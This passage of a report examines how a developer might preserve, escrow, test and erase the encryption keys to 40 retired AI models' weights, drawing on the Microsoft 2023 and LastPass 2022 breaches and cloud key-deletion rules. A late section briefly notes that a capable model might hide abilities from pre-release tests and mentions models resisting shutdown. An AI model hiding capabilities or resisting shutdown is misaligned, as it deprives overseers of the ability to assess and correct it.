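Making the interval between tests five times longer raises the risk of losing the models about 1,500 times. The models are lost only if six separate faults occur, in two HSMs and four shares. When faults are rare, the chance that m of them fall within one interval grows roughly as $T^m$, while the number of intervals in 30 years shrinks as 1/T. The risk therefore grows roughly as $T^{m-1}$, so with six faults, a fivefold longer interval would raise it by up to 3,125 times. Archives with more redundancy gain more from frequent tests, because each test lets staff replace one failed part before the next fails.

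That gain depends on faults arriving separately. If one bad batch of cards or one wrong instruction disables everything at once, a test reveals the loss sooner but can't undo it. The calculation also covers only faults that nobody notices until a test. The developer learns of a custodian's resignation or death without one, so the turnover model covers those losses separately.

### When the test itself is the danger

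Every test carries risk. Custodians travel with their cards, type PINs in front of cameras and unlock an HSM that could unwrap all 40 data keys. Testing the backup shares brings four of them into the same room as the encrypted root key, which the arrangement is meant to prevent. A test can also destroy keys, since some HSMs wipe them after several failed logins.

By the figures above, testing every year instead of every five years adds 24 sessions over 30 years and cuts the risk of losing the models by 0.27 percentage points. If theft and loss are equally bad, the extra sessions are worthwhile only if each has less than about a 1-in-9,000 chance of leaking the keys. For a developer that considers theft ten times worse, that chance would need to be below 1 in 90,000. Nobody can estimate the chance of a leak well enough to tell whether a real session meets either limit, so the case for a special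 session every year is weaker than it looks from the loss figures alone.

Most tests don't need a special session, because the developer already unlocks an HSM to wrap the data keys of newly retired models, to register new custodians and to renew the backup shares each year. Reproducing the check value, opening the test file and decrypting one chunk from each model would add perhaps an hour to one of these sessions. Staff can test the new shares as they issue them, before the shares leave the building.

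Full restorations expose the most, but the developer can keep them rare. Whenever it replaces its HSMs, about every six years, it could restore the model in each design family whose theft would do the least harm. If it has already published the weights of an archived model, that model is the obvious choice, since a leak would reveal nothing new.

Once the developer stops releasing models, this routine work ends and dedicated test sessions are needed. Whoever then holds the archive has to pay for travel, equipment and witnesses to test models that may earn nothing. The developer should set aside money for these sessions while it still has some, and make a particular office responsible for calling them.

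## Key escrow and the risk of theft from extra copies

A developer that has gone out of business can't hold test sessions or replace its custodians. For the 40 models to stay readable after that, somebody outside the company has to be able to recover the root key. Escrow means depositing a key, or the means to recover it, with a party other than its ordinary user. It protects the archive against the developer's failure, but each deposit adds a place where a thief could try to steal the key.

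### Where a spare key can go

The cheapest spare keys are copies kept inside the firm, such as those in the second HSM and the encrypted backup in the example archive. They protect against a fire or a broken device, but they don't help if the firm closes or a new owner wants to get rid of the archive.

A commercial escrow agent keeps a copy of the key under contract for a fee. Its staff don't answer to the developer's chief executive, and it may outlive the developer if someone keeps paying the fee. But agents can also merge or fail, and an agent that holds keys for many clients is a more valuable target for thieves than any one client.

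A government department or a public archive usually lasts longer than a company and doesn't need to profit from the deposit, but a depositor has little control over it. A later government may want the models for itself, or may cut the budget of the office that looks after the key.

The developer can also use secret sharing to split the key among several institutions, such as a law firm, a university library and an escrow company, so that any two can recover it together. No institution can use the key alone, and the key can still be recovered if one of them disappears.

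*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) describes systems that encrypt each data key under a recovery agent's key and store the result beside the data, so the agent has to protect only its own key. An archive could escrow its root key this way without handing it over. It could then change agents without collecting anything from the old one, as long as it destroyed every copy of the root key encrypted for that agent. But if the agent uses one key for all its clients, the theft of that key puts all of them at risk.

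Whatever form the deposit takes, the escrow agent should not also hold the weight files, so that anyone who steals its key has nothing to decrypt. Another institution must keep a copy of the files, or the key will be useless once the archive is gone.

### What another copy adds and removes

Suppose that over the life of the archive each copy of the key has a probability l of being lost and a probability t of being stolen, independently of the other copies. With n full copies,

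$$P_{\text{all lost}} = l^n, \qquad P_{\text{at least one stolen}} = 1-(1-t)^n.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that each copy of a key has a 5% chance of being lost (l) and a 1% chance of being stolen (t). With three independent copies, the chance of losing all of them is 0.0125% and the chance that at least one is stolen is 2.97%. Loss becomes 400 times less likely and theft about three times as likely.

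Most of the benefit of extra copies of a key comes from the second copy. It cuts the chance of loss by 4.75 percentage points and adds 0.99 points of theft risk, so it is worth having unless theft is more than about 4.8 times as bad as loss. The third copy cuts the chance of loss by only 0.24 points and adds another 0.98 points of theft risk, so it is worth having only if the developer considers theft less than a quarter as bad as loss.

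Splitting the key into shares held by three institutions, any two of which can recover it, makes both loss and theft less likely than keeping a single copy. The earlier formulas for lockout and collusion among custodians also apply to institutions, with l in place of p and t in place of q. They give a 0.73% chance of loss and a 0.03% chance of theft.

These figures depend on the copies being independent of one another. The last two columns of the table assume that, one time in ten, whatever happens to one copy or share happens to all of them. The cause could be a flaw in software that every institution uses, or a single official with power over all of them.

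| Arrangement | Lost | Stolen | Lost, with shared fate one time in ten | Stolen, with shared fate one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Two full copies | 0.25% | 1.99% | 0.73% | 1.89% |
| Three full copies | 0.0125% | 2.97% | 0.51% | 2.77% |
| Shares, 2 of 3 institutions | 0.73% | 0.03% | 1.15% | 0.13% |
| Shares, 3 of 5 institutions | 0.12% | 0.001% | 0.60% | 0.10% |
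| The developer's own copy, plus shares in 2 of 3 institutions | 0.036% | 1.03% | 0.53% | 1.03% |

Correlation slightly lowers the chance of theft for full copies, because some thefts that would have happened separately now happen together. It raises the chance of loss about 40-fold for three full copies. For shares, it raises the chances of both loss and theft, and the chance of theft for three of five institutions grows about a hundredfold. If the copies were always lost or stolen together, every row would return to 5% and 1%. Adding two more institutions therefore helps less than making sure that the first three have different owners, software and, preferably, countries.

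The last row is most relevant to the example archive because the developer would keep its own arrangements and add escrow to them. Adding key shares held by three institutions makes loss about 140 times less likely than with the developer's copy alone and hardly changes the risk of theft. Adding a second full copy at one agent instead would leave a higher risk of both loss and theft than adding the shares.

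### The argument over the Clipper chip

For three decades, security researchers have opposed key escrow designed to give governments access to encrypted data. In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, an encryption device for which the government would hold a master key in escrow and release it to law enforcement. Later proposals let approved companies hold the keys. Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, set out the risks in a 1997 paper. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) reports that the government gave up its push for escrow in 2000, under pressure from industry and resistance from some allies. Most of the same people wrote the 2015 paper when officials in Washington and London revived the idea.

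Critics of key escrow argue that it creates a second way to read encrypted data that the user can't control or detect. The escrow agent's staff can abuse this access for money, for a cause or under blackmail, and the agent's store of keys attracts attackers who wouldn't have targeted any single user. They also argue that escrow systems are hard to build correctly. Researchers found several failures in the standard behind the Clipper chip, even though the National Security Agency had designed it.

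Having to answer many requests quickly makes each of these risks worse. In 1997 the US government wanted escrow agents to respond within two hours, day and night, to requests that might have come from more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies. In that time, an agent would have had to check the officer's identity, the court order and the target. Abelson and colleagues added in 2015 that responding this fast makes it impractical to keep keys offline or split them among several holders, as engineers normally do with very valuable credentials.

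The 1997 paper also explains why an owner's recovery of its own data is a different problem. A caller who loses the key to a telephone conversation can agree on a new one at once, and a signer can revoke a lost key. Recovery is useful only for stored data that nobody can reproduce, and retired weights fit that description well. For such data, Abelson and colleagues consider it reasonable to share a key among several people, keep backup keys in a local registry or keep careful backups of the readable data.

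| Objection to escrow | Mandated access to everyone's messages | A developer's voluntary escrow of its own archive |
|---|---|---|
| A second way to read the data | Users can't refuse it, and it works without their knowledge | The owner chooses it and can insist on notice, but a thief could still use it |
| Dishonest insiders | Staff at perhaps thousands of agents | Staff at a few institutions, with a quorum as a check |
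| A concentrated target | The messages of every user of an agent | 40 models, or more if the agent serves several developers |
| Rushed decisions | Release within two hours | Release can take months, so the shares can stay offline |
| Unmanageable scale | Millions of users and hundreds of billions of message keys | One root key |
| Keeping keys that users would otherwise delete | Old conversations stay readable | No change, since an archive has to keep its keys |
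| Identifying who is asking | Strangers, from thousands of agencies | Known colleagues at first, strangers later |

Most of the case against mandated escrow therefore doesn't apply to a weight archive. The risks that still apply are insider abuse and the concentration of keys in one place that attackers can target, and they are the reasons to give an escrow agent a share of the key instead of a full copy. Checking that a request is legitimate is a harder problem. "The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" (1997) argues that a firm can run its own key recovery safely because the people involved often know one another, and a supervisor can judge a request by its urgency and by shared experience. An escrow agent can't judge a request that way if it comes 20 years after the deposit, from the liquidator of a company whose staff have all left.

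### A key that should have been retired: Microsoft, 2023

In May 2023 hackers whom Microsoft and others link to the Chinese state began reading the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the official American inquiry, describes how they used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to forge login tokens, the signed messages that show a mail server that a user has already logged in.

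Microsoft had meant to retire that key in March 2021. It changed keys of this type by hand, and stopped changing them in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no alarm for keys that were too old. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's mail service checked tokens let it open company and government mailboxes too. The thieves got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

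Nobody has established how the thieves got Microsoft's signing key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider when the key was made. In September 2023 it said that a crash dump, a snapshot of memory saved when a program fails, had most probably captured the key, and that staff had then moved the file to a less protected network. Two months later Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had never found a dump containing the key, but it did not correct its public account until March 2024. Its leading hypothesis is still that staff errors caused the key to leave the secure signing system, and that the thieves reached it through the account of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought.

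Revoking the key limited the damage, although the hackers still had the emails they had copied. The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail on 15 June. The next day it got several alerts from an alarm it had built on a log that Microsoft supplied only to premium customers, and it contacted Microsoft. Microsoft revoked the key on 24 June. The hackers almost immediately tried to get back in with phishing emails, which suggests that they had lost their access.

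The same kind of theft could happen to a weight archive, but the developer couldn't cancel the stolen data key, and if the thief decrypted the files on another computer, no log at the developer would record it. The suspected route also points to a risk that the formulas leave out. They count the copies that a developer makes on purpose, but a crash dump or an automatic disk backup can add a copy that nobody knows about. The root key is fairly safe from this inside an HSM, but a data key is exposed during the hours when an ordinary computer uses it to restore a model. Staff should therefore switch off crash dumps and automatic backups on that computer before the key arrives.

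### One decryption key in four vaults: LastPass, 2022

LastPass sells a password manager, which stores customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. In 2022 a thief copied its backup database, and in November 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined the company £1,228,283. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), the backup was in Amazon's cloud storage and LastPass stored the backup's encryption key only in encrypted form, so a thief needed three keys to read the backup: one to access the storage, the one that encrypted the backup, and one to decrypt that encryption key.

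LastPass stored its encrypted backup key separately from the key that decrypted it. In August 2022 a thief broke into a software developer's laptop and copied source code that included the encrypted backup key. LastPass judged that this was safe because only four senior engineers had the decryption key, each in their own work vault. It replaced the storage access keys between 16 and 18 August.

By then the thief had reached one of the four engineers, who ran a home media server called Plex on a personal computer. The thief used a known flaw in that version of Plex to install software that recorded keystrokes and captured the engineer's master password. LastPass allowed staff to open their work vaults on personal computers and to link work and private vaults under one master password. The ICO found that these were the two failures behind the breach. On 20 August the thief exported the engineer's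 vault, which held the missing decryption key and a storage access key, and by 22 September had copied the backups.

Amazon then sent an alert on 15 October, but LastPass's security team learned of it only on 2 November. LastPass was separating from a sister company at the time. The address list for such alerts included one LastPass manager, everyone else on it worked for the sister company, and the two groups were unsure who should investigate. Companies reorganise several times in 30 years, so an archive's alarms need as much attention as its list of custodians.

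Each engineer had a full copy and no quorum was needed. With four full copies and a 1% chance of theft for each, the formula gives a 3.9% chance that a thief gets at least one. The real chance was higher because the copies were on computers the company did not manage.

The theft did less harm because customers' passwords had a layer of encryption that LastPass itself couldn't remove. The thief got the email addresses of about 1.6 million British customers in readable form, but the passwords in their vaults stayed encrypted with keys derived from each customer's master password, which LastPass never held. The ICO saw no evidence that the thief had read the passwords.

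Investigators think thieves have since decrypted some of the password vaults stolen from LastPass in 2022. Anyone with a copy of a vault can guess at a weak master password on their own computer. *Experts Trace $35m in Stolen Crypto to LastPass Breach*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, linked the vaults to $28 million in thefts from 2024 and early 2025 and a further $7 million in September 2025. *2025 Cryptocurrency Theft Connected to 2022 LastPass Breach*, from Red Sky Alliance, reports that the US Secret Service, which seized more than $23 million in 2025, told a court that the thieves had found victims' keys by decrypting data from a password manager. Such tracing relies on inference from payment patterns, but the two accounts agree. LastPass has since raised the default number of calculations needed to test each guess from 100,100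 to 600,000, but this doesn't protect the copies already stolen.

A developer can get the same protection by giving the escrow agent only shares of a root key, or a root key encrypted under another key that the agent doesn't have. This would be stronger than password protection, because a random 256-bit key can't be guessed the way a password can.

### Whether a retired model becomes less dangerous

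The protection the deposits need depends on what a thief would gain. RAND describes weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing, and says that stealing them would give an attacker nearly unrestrained ability to abuse the model. Its main study, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, reached its final version in 2024. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study, says it covers 38 distinct methods of attack and defines five levels of security against attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo lists methods that include bribery, extortion, planted job applicants, vendors with access to information and armed break-ins. An escrow agent is a vendor, and its staff are as open to bribery and threats as the developer's.

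For models in use, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites at the highest security level, with hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to research know-how, which is scattered across code, documents and people's memories, whereas weights are a single digital object that a company can keep in one place. Encrypting the weights makes them easier still to protect, because the company then only has to guard a 32-byte key. Escrow reduces this advantage by putting copies of the key in more places.

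An argument for relaxing controls over time is that a thief gains only whatever advantage the stolen model has over those anyone can already get. Once a better model is free to download, the old weights have little value to a competitor or a criminal, and the techniques behind them will have spread or gone out of date.

However, a model's abilities do not fade in storage. If the model in Häggström's example could help build a biological weapon in 2026, it could still do so in 2050, on cheaper hardware. A thief could also train it further with methods that did not exist when the developer judged it safe to archive. Later models may share its design or some of its training, so the old weights could help an attacker look for weaknesses in them. Weights can also contain fragments of private text from the training data, which remain private regardless of the model's age.

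The first argument is stronger for most models, because public models have usually caught up with retired ones and a thief would rather use the newer system. But it fails for the models whose theft would do the most harm, and nobody can be sure at retirement which those are. The developer can respond to this uncertainty by holding off on an extra deposit, because it can easily add one later but can't reliably take one back. For example, by the earlier figures, a developer that thinks theft would be ten times as bad as loss would not make a second full copy, but it could add one ten years later if it then thinks theft would be only three times as bad.

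The developer doesn't need one policy for all 40 models. It can put the few it worries about under a separate root key with no outside deposit, and accept that they may become unreadable if the developer fails. It can put the rest under a root key with shares at three institutions, and review which models belong in each group whenever it replaces its HSMs, since it has to rewrap the data keys then.

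### When an escrow agent may release a key

An escrow agreement must specify what event allows the agent to release the key, because the agent will probably have to decide after the people who signed the agreement have left. Under any condition, the agent could release the key when it shouldn't or refuse when it should.

| Condition for release | How the agent could release wrongly | How the agent could wrongly refuse |
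|---|---|---|
| The developer asks | Somebody forges the request, or a hostile buyer now controls the developer | Nobody with authority to ask is left |
| The developer shows that it has lost its own key | Staff fake the loss to obtain a copy outside the usual controls | Managers hide the loss out of embarrassment |
| The developer becomes insolvent or closes | A company in bankruptcy protection recovers and still wants its secrets | The developer merges, so no insolvency ever happens |
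| The developer stops confirming that it can use the key | An employee forgets to send the confirmation | An employee keeps sending it without testing anything |
| A fixed date arrives | The model is still dangerous | The developer fails before that date and its successor has to wait |
| Other named institutions agree | They collude, or one government presses them all | Too few of them still exist |

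The fourth condition needs the least judgement, and it would also have exposed a case like Prime Trust's, where a company kept wallets that it couldn't open. But a forgotten confirmation can cause a false alarm. If the developer forgets an annual confirmation 2% of the time, the chance of at least one missed confirmation in 30 years is 45%. Requiring two misses in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 1% but adds a year's delay. The confirmation should include the result of a real test, such as the root key's check value produced in front of a witness, so that the developer can't confirm out of habit alone.

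Delay is the archive's best defence against a false request. In mandated escrow the agent must keep the release secret from the owner, and Abelson and colleagues point out that this removes the owner's vigilance, the first line of defence against misuse. A developer can instead require the agent to notify several named offices as soon as a request arrives, wait 90 days, and refuse if any of them objects with reasons. A forged request then fails if at least one office reads the notice and objects.

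After the developer closes, nobody is left to object, so the agreement should give the other institutions that hold shares the right to do so. It should also name the body that will receive the key. Otherwise, the agent may have no rule for choosing between a liquidator who wants to sell the weights, a research institute that wants to study them and former employees who want them deleted, and a court may decide instead.

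The agreement can limit which keys are released as well as when. The institutions can combine their shares inside an HSM that releases only the data key for the requested model, encrypted for the recipient's computer, as in an ordinary restoration. They keep the means to decrypt the other 39 models. This works only if someone maintains an HSM after the developer is gone, so the contract should also provide for a full handover of the escrowed key, on paper if necessary, in case no working HSM is left.

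## Destroying weights by destroying their keys, on purpose or by accident

The extra copies that protect the 40 models against loss also make them harder to delete. A developer can make an encrypted model unrecoverable without touching its files by destroying every copy of the decryption key, a method called cryptographic erasure. Accidentally losing every copy of the key has the same effect, and in either case the files look the same as before.

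### What erasure requires

NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the American government's guide to wiping storage, was last revised in September 2025. It now refers readers to other standards for most wiping techniques, but it kept and expanded its own instructions for cryptographic erasure. According to NIST's public draft from July 2025, destroying a key usually takes a fraction of a second, however much data it protects, and cloud customers may have no other option because they can't reach the disks.

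The method works only if the data was encrypted from the start. The draft advises against it if a device held unencrypted data before somebody turned on encryption, or if nobody knows whether it did. Retired weights can easily have been stored unencrypted at some point, because a model spends months on training and serving machines before it reaches the archive. Destroying the root key has no effect on an unencrypted snapshot on a training disk.

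The encryption must also be strong, because an attacker without the key can try to break the key or the cipher, whichever is weaker. According to BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software, the minimum strength in the final version is 128 bits. The archive's 256-bit keys exceed that, but a quantum computer might break an older public-key method that protected them during transfer between two HSMs.

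Finally, the developer has to destroy every copy of the key, including the backup or escrowed copies that a well-run archive makes deliberately. The draft warns against relying on erasure when such copies exist, unless the organisation is highly confident about how and where it stored them.

| What is left behind | What a thief would also need | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A working HSM with the root key | A quorum of cards, the wrapped data keys and the encrypted files | Wipe every HSM, including retired ones |
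| An encrypted backup of the root key | Four shares, the wrapped data keys and the encrypted files | Destroy every backup |
| Escrowed shares of the root key at three institutions, any two of which are enough | The wrapped data keys and the encrypted files | Have at least two institutions destroy their shares |
| Shares kept by former custodians | An old encrypted backup, the wrapped data keys and the encrypted files | Destroy the backups, since it can't be sure of collecting every share |
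| A data key copied during a restoration | That model's encrypted files | Destroy the files, because no other key matters any more |
| Readable weights on a serving machine or training disk | Nothing | Wipe or destroy the disk |

When any k of n shares can recover a key, the developer has to destroy n − k + 1 of them to make recovery impossible. That is two of the three institutions' shares, or four of the custodians' seven. The developer can't tell whether a holder kept a copy, so destroying what the shares unlock is safer than relying on the holders to destroy their shares.

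The number of things to destroy grows with the archive's age. If the developer replaces its HSMs four times in 30 years, it will have owned five pairs of HSMs. With two encrypted backups for each pair, 20 objects will have held a root key. If each had an independent 1% chance of escaping destruction, the chance that at least one still exists is 18%. An old root key matters as much as the current one for as long as an old tape still holds data keys wrapped under it.

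Destroying the objects also takes care. Overwriting a file on a memory stick can miss spare areas that the user can't address, and bending or cutting a device may leave parts that a laboratory can read. The draft advises against shredding or pulverising electronic storage for anything but the least sensitive data, which leaves burning, melting and disintegration. Paper shares should also be burned.

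### Erasing one model and keeping 39

Each model has its own data key, so the developer can erase one model's weights without erasing the others. It could do this by destroying every copy of that model's 40-byte wrapped data key, but staff would have to fetch every tape that holds the weights, because each contains a copy.

A developer with 40 archived models can erase one without finding every copy of its wrapped key by changing the root key. The HSMs wrap the other 39 data keys under a new root key, staff check that all 39 open, and the custodians destroy the old root key in every form. Any copy of the unwanted model's wrapped key on a distant tape is then useless. The old wrapped keys of the other 39 models become useless too, so a mistake could lose some of those models. The developer should therefore have a separate root key from the beginning for models that it may want to erase in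 a hurry.

### Why nobody can prove it

Cryptographic erasure destroys the key but leaves the encrypted data in place, so an inspector can't confirm it by reading the disk, as they could after an ordinary wipe. NIST's draft says assurance comes from following the right steps, and BitRaser reports that the final version requires detailed records of how the organisation handled its keys.

A witness can watch staff wipe two HSMs and burn a backup, and can compare serial numbers with the log of the founding ceremony, but can't confirm that no other copy of the key exists. An administrator may have kept a data key from a restoration ten years earlier, and no record would show it. A developer therefore can't prove that it no longer has a key, although it can prove that it still has one by using it in front of somebody.

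Outsiders also have difficulty confirming that an archive the developer claims to keep can still be decrypted. If the key is lost, the tapes remain in the vault, their checksums still match, and the developer still pays for storage.

### Deletion in a cloud key service

If a developer keeps its root key in a commercial cloud, an ordinary administrator's account can be used to delete the key and so destroy all 40 models. Cloud providers normally delay key deletion because of this danger.

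AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes customers choose a waiting period before it deletes a key. Customers can cancel the deletion during that period but can't use the key. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* describes a similar delay. Customers can't recover a key once the delay is over, although traces may stay in Google's systems for up to 45 more days. Google Cloud's *Key version states* adds that customers can set the delay only when they create the key.

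Microsoft keeps deleted keys for a retention period, during which customers can restore them. Trend Micro, a security company, reports that since February 2025 customers can't turn this off for key vaults, Microsoft's standard key store. But purge protection, a separate setting, is off by default, and without it an administrator with the right permission can permanently remove a deleted key before the period ends. Once a customer turns purge protection on, nobody, including Microsoft, can override it. The same defaults apply to keys in Microsoft's dedicated HSM service, according to its *Managed HSM soft-delete overview*.

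| Provider | Default wait | Range the customer can choose | Main weakness for an archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 30 days | 7 to 30 days | Even the longest wait is short |
| Google Cloud | 30 days | 24 hours to 120 days | The customer can't lengthen the wait later |
| Microsoft | 90 days | 7 to 90 days | Purge protection is off unless the customer turns it on |

AWS lets customers set an alarm that goes off if anyone tries to use a key that is awaiting deletion. This works well for a key that a website needs every minute, but an archive may not need its key at all during the wait. If someone schedules the deletion at a random moment, and staff use the key at regular intervals longer than the wait, the chance that an attempted use falls within the wait is the length of the wait divided by the interval.

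| Waiting period | Key used every quarter | Every year | Every six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 33% | 8% | 1.4% |
| 90 days | 99% | 25% | 4% |
| 120 days | 100% | 33% | 5% |

An archive therefore needs an alert when somebody schedules a key for deletion. AWS logs that event, and Google Cloud can send an alert for it. The alert has to reach someone who knows what the key is for.

A copy of the root key kept outside the cloud may not be enough to recover the data. AWS lets customers import their own root key, but if they later delete that key from the service, importing the same 32 bytes again won't let them decrypt their old data. AWS ties data encrypted with a symmetric key to the specific key entry that encrypted it, and a new entry has a different identity even if it holds the same key. A developer that keeps a copy of its root key in a safe as a backup might discover this only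 after the deletion. It should also wrap each data key under a root key in its own HSM.

Deleting a private key from AWS leaves copies of its public key elsewhere. People can keep encrypting with those copies, and they get no warning that the results can't be decrypted.

### Closed accounts, departing staff and tidy colleagues

A key can be lost without anyone choosing to delete it. When a customer closes an AWS account, the keys in it become inaccessible. After a merger, for example, a finance department that has never heard of the archive may close the account to stop a monthly charge.

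Companies also remove departing employees' accounts automatically. This is good security practice, but it can destroy whatever only those accounts could open. LastPass kept the decryption key for its backups in the work vaults of four senior engineers. If a company with that arrangement deleted each vault when its owner left and gave no copy to the successor, the key would be lost when the fourth engineer left, even though every step had followed the rules.

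HSMs can also wipe themselves, for instance after several wrong PINs or signs of tampering. By design, this happens whether the wrong PINs come from a thief or from a custodian who has forgotten the right one. If both of the developer's HSMs wipe themselves because the same PIN was recorded wrongly, only the backup shares are left. Five custodians have to agree before anyone can read a model, but zeroization needs no quorum, and one person alone with some HSMs could wipe them by repeatedly entering wrong PINs. Someone who could open the safes at both sites could destroy the HSMs and the encrypted backups without any custodian's help.

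Ordinary clean-up may be the most likely way to lose weights through deleted keys, because removing unused keys saves money and leaves less for an attacker to find. In June 2026 AWS described a new tool that reports when each key was last used, and it published a script for listing the idle ones. But AWS warned in the same post that a key may sit idle for months and still be necessary for reading old files. A disk attached to a running server, for example, can go for years without contacting the key service, because the hardware keeps a working copy of its data key. If someone deletes the root key during that time, the server keeps working until it restarts or someone detaches the disk, and the disk's data is then lost.

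AWS's record of when a key was last used can mislead the owner of an archive. AWS began tracking use in most regions on 23 April 2026, so a key that an archive last used in 2024 has no recorded use. Customers can now block the deletion of any key used within a set period, such as the past 365 days, but this doesn't protect the key to an archive that has been idle for longer. AWS also doesn't record what data a key has encrypted, or how much, so an administrator has to find that out some other way. AWS advises customers in its documentation not to rely on the date of last use alone. It recommends disabling a key before deleting it and watching for errors, but an idle archive won't produce any because nothing is trying to decrypt it.

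The AWS post describes data loss from mistaken deletions but names no customer, and companies have little reason to publish such accidents. In a documented case from 2017, an authorized GitLab engineer accidentally deleted data, but no key. GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy. If the engineer had deleted the only key to the database, that copy would have helped only if it was unencrypted or encrypted with a different key.

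### Making deletion slow and visible

Stopping the use of a key should be quick, and destroying it should be slow. Disabling a cloud key prevents its use within seconds or minutes, and an administrator can reverse the step. With that option available, even an emergency rarely calls for immediate destruction. The developer of the 40 models could adopt these rules:

- One authorised person can disable a key, but destroying it takes the same five of seven custodians as reading a model, and a written reason. In a cloud service, the developer can approximate this by giving the two permissions to different people.
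- The key stays disabled until staff have next tried to open every archive copy. Google Cloud gives similar advice for a process that runs every quarter, which is to wait until it has run once without the key. It adds that such checks can't guarantee that nobody needs the key.
- Scheduling a deletion sends an alert to several offices, at least one of them outside the team that manages the keys. Staff send a test alert each year.
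- A register links every key to the models and tapes it opens, with its check value and the location of each copy. The key's own name or description in the management console should repeat the essential part ("opens 40 retired models, do not delete"), because a person cleaning up old keys will look there and may not know that the register exists.
- The developer turns on purge protection, chooses the longest wait on offer when it creates the key, and puts the archive in an account with nothing else in it, so that closing a project doesn't close the archive.

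Wrapped data keys and HSM passwords need the same attention, because staff may put them in a password store, whose deletion rules can be looser than those for keys. Google Cloud's store for such secrets, for instance, destroys them immediately on request unless the customer has turned on a delay.

These safeguards also make deliberate erasure harder, because a developer that keeps a second HSM in another city has to destroy the keys there too. The same set of keys can't make accidental loss very unlikely and complete erasure very easy, so the developer has to decide for each model whether it is more worried about losing the weights or failing to erase them.

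### When a developer might want erasure

Suspected theft is seldom a good reason to destroy a model's weights. If a thief has the files and the data key, erasing the developer's copy deprives only the developer. If the thief has just the encrypted files, the developer can make them useless and still keep the model. It decrypts its own copy and encrypts it again under a new data key, and each step takes about 17 minutes for one terabyte at a gigabyte per second. It then moves the other models to a new root key and destroys the old root key and the old data key. The developer has to replace both keys because the thief probably took the wrapped data key along with the files and could unwrap it years later after obtaining the old root key.

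*Claude's Constitution* already makes room for legal orders. A developer might also find that a retired model is more dangerous than it thought. Häggström considers this plausible, because tests before release can miss abilities and a capable model might hide them. He wants developers to be able to shut such a system down at once, and imagines data centres with petrol in the sprinklers. Destroying keys is a poor substitute while the model is in service, because the weights are readable in the memory of the machines running it. Cutting the power clears that memory but not the disks. Cryptographic erasure suits the period after retirement, when the developer has already removed the readable copies.

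A promise to keep weights is a reason not to destroy their keys. Anthropic said it aimed to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors", and destroying every key is irreversible. A developer that has made such a promise could first destroy the escrowed shares and keep the model offline under its own root key. That removes some of the risk of theft and lets the developer decide later whether to erase the model. If the danger is too great for any form of storage, the developer should publish its decision to erase the model, because otherwise outsiders will go on believing that it exists.

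### If a model may have interests

For people who take seriously the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences or experiences, retiring a model is very different from losing its key. A retired model can run again unless its key is lost. If the key is lost through neglect, the developer has deleted the model without deciding to or weighing its interests.

Sceptics answer that stored weights are numbers on a tape and compute nothing, so nothing in the archive could notice the loss of the key. If the model was harmed at all, that happened when the developer stopped running it, and the people who lose out when the key is lost are researchers and former users. Those who take model interests seriously can reply that most people think death harms a person even if it comes during sleep, because it takes away the life that would have followed. That reply fails if nobody was ever going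 to run the model again, as the critics at Anima Labs feared, because losing the key then removes only a theoretical possibility. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how likely the developer was to use the archive.

The two views lead to different rules about who can decide to destroy the weights. For a sceptic, the weights are company property with some historical and scientific value. The managers responsible for the archive can approve erasure, subject to the law and the company's promises, and can let an archive lapse when it costs more than it is worth. Someone who takes a model's possible interests seriously would not leave the decision to the people whose budget would benefit. They would want somebody with a duty to argue the model's side, a written decision even when the only reason is a lack of money, and a preference for reversible steps. This concern can still allow deletion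 in some cases. Häggström thinks some precaution about AI welfare is warranted, but he would delete a sufficiently dangerous model.

Custodians could ask a model whether it consents to erasure, but its answer would settle little. Anthropic interviews models before retiring them but doesn't commit to acting on the preferences they express. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed generally neutral views about being retired. Retirement with the weights preserved differs from erasure, so interviewers would have to ask about erasure separately. Anthropic also says it partly addresses models' resistance to shutdown by training them to see such situations more positively. A calm answer may therefore reflect that training and would be weak evidence of consent.

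On either view, a developer that finds its key is gone should say so. Sceptics would say that researchers and users need to know, and that the developer should withdraw its promise to preserve the weights. People worried about model interests would add that if the loss goes unreported, no one can ask how it happened, and 40 terabytes of data that no one can decrypt stay in the vault, still labelled as the models.

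## When courts and governments demand the keys

Courts, police forces and regulators can order a developer to open an archived model, and a court can also forbid it to erase the model or destroy its key. Nearly all the published experience comes from disputes over email and cloud storage, because no order for the keys to an AI developer's weight archive is publicly known. That is only weak evidence that no such order has been made, because several of the laws involved let officials impose secrecy. For example, the British government refused for almost two years to confirm that it had given Apple an order about encryption.

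### Three kinds of demand

A court or government can order a company to hand over a key, to decrypt the data and hand over the result, or to keep the data and its key for a case. In the example archive of 40 models, the effect depends on which key the order covers.

| Demand | What officials get | Effect on the other 39 models |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the root key | Every model whose wrapped data key and files they can obtain | Exposed |
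| Hand over one data key | One model, if they have its files | None |
| Decrypt one model and hand over the weights | One model in readable form | None |
| Keep one model and its key | Nothing yet | The developer can still erase them, if it takes care not to lose the model it must keep |

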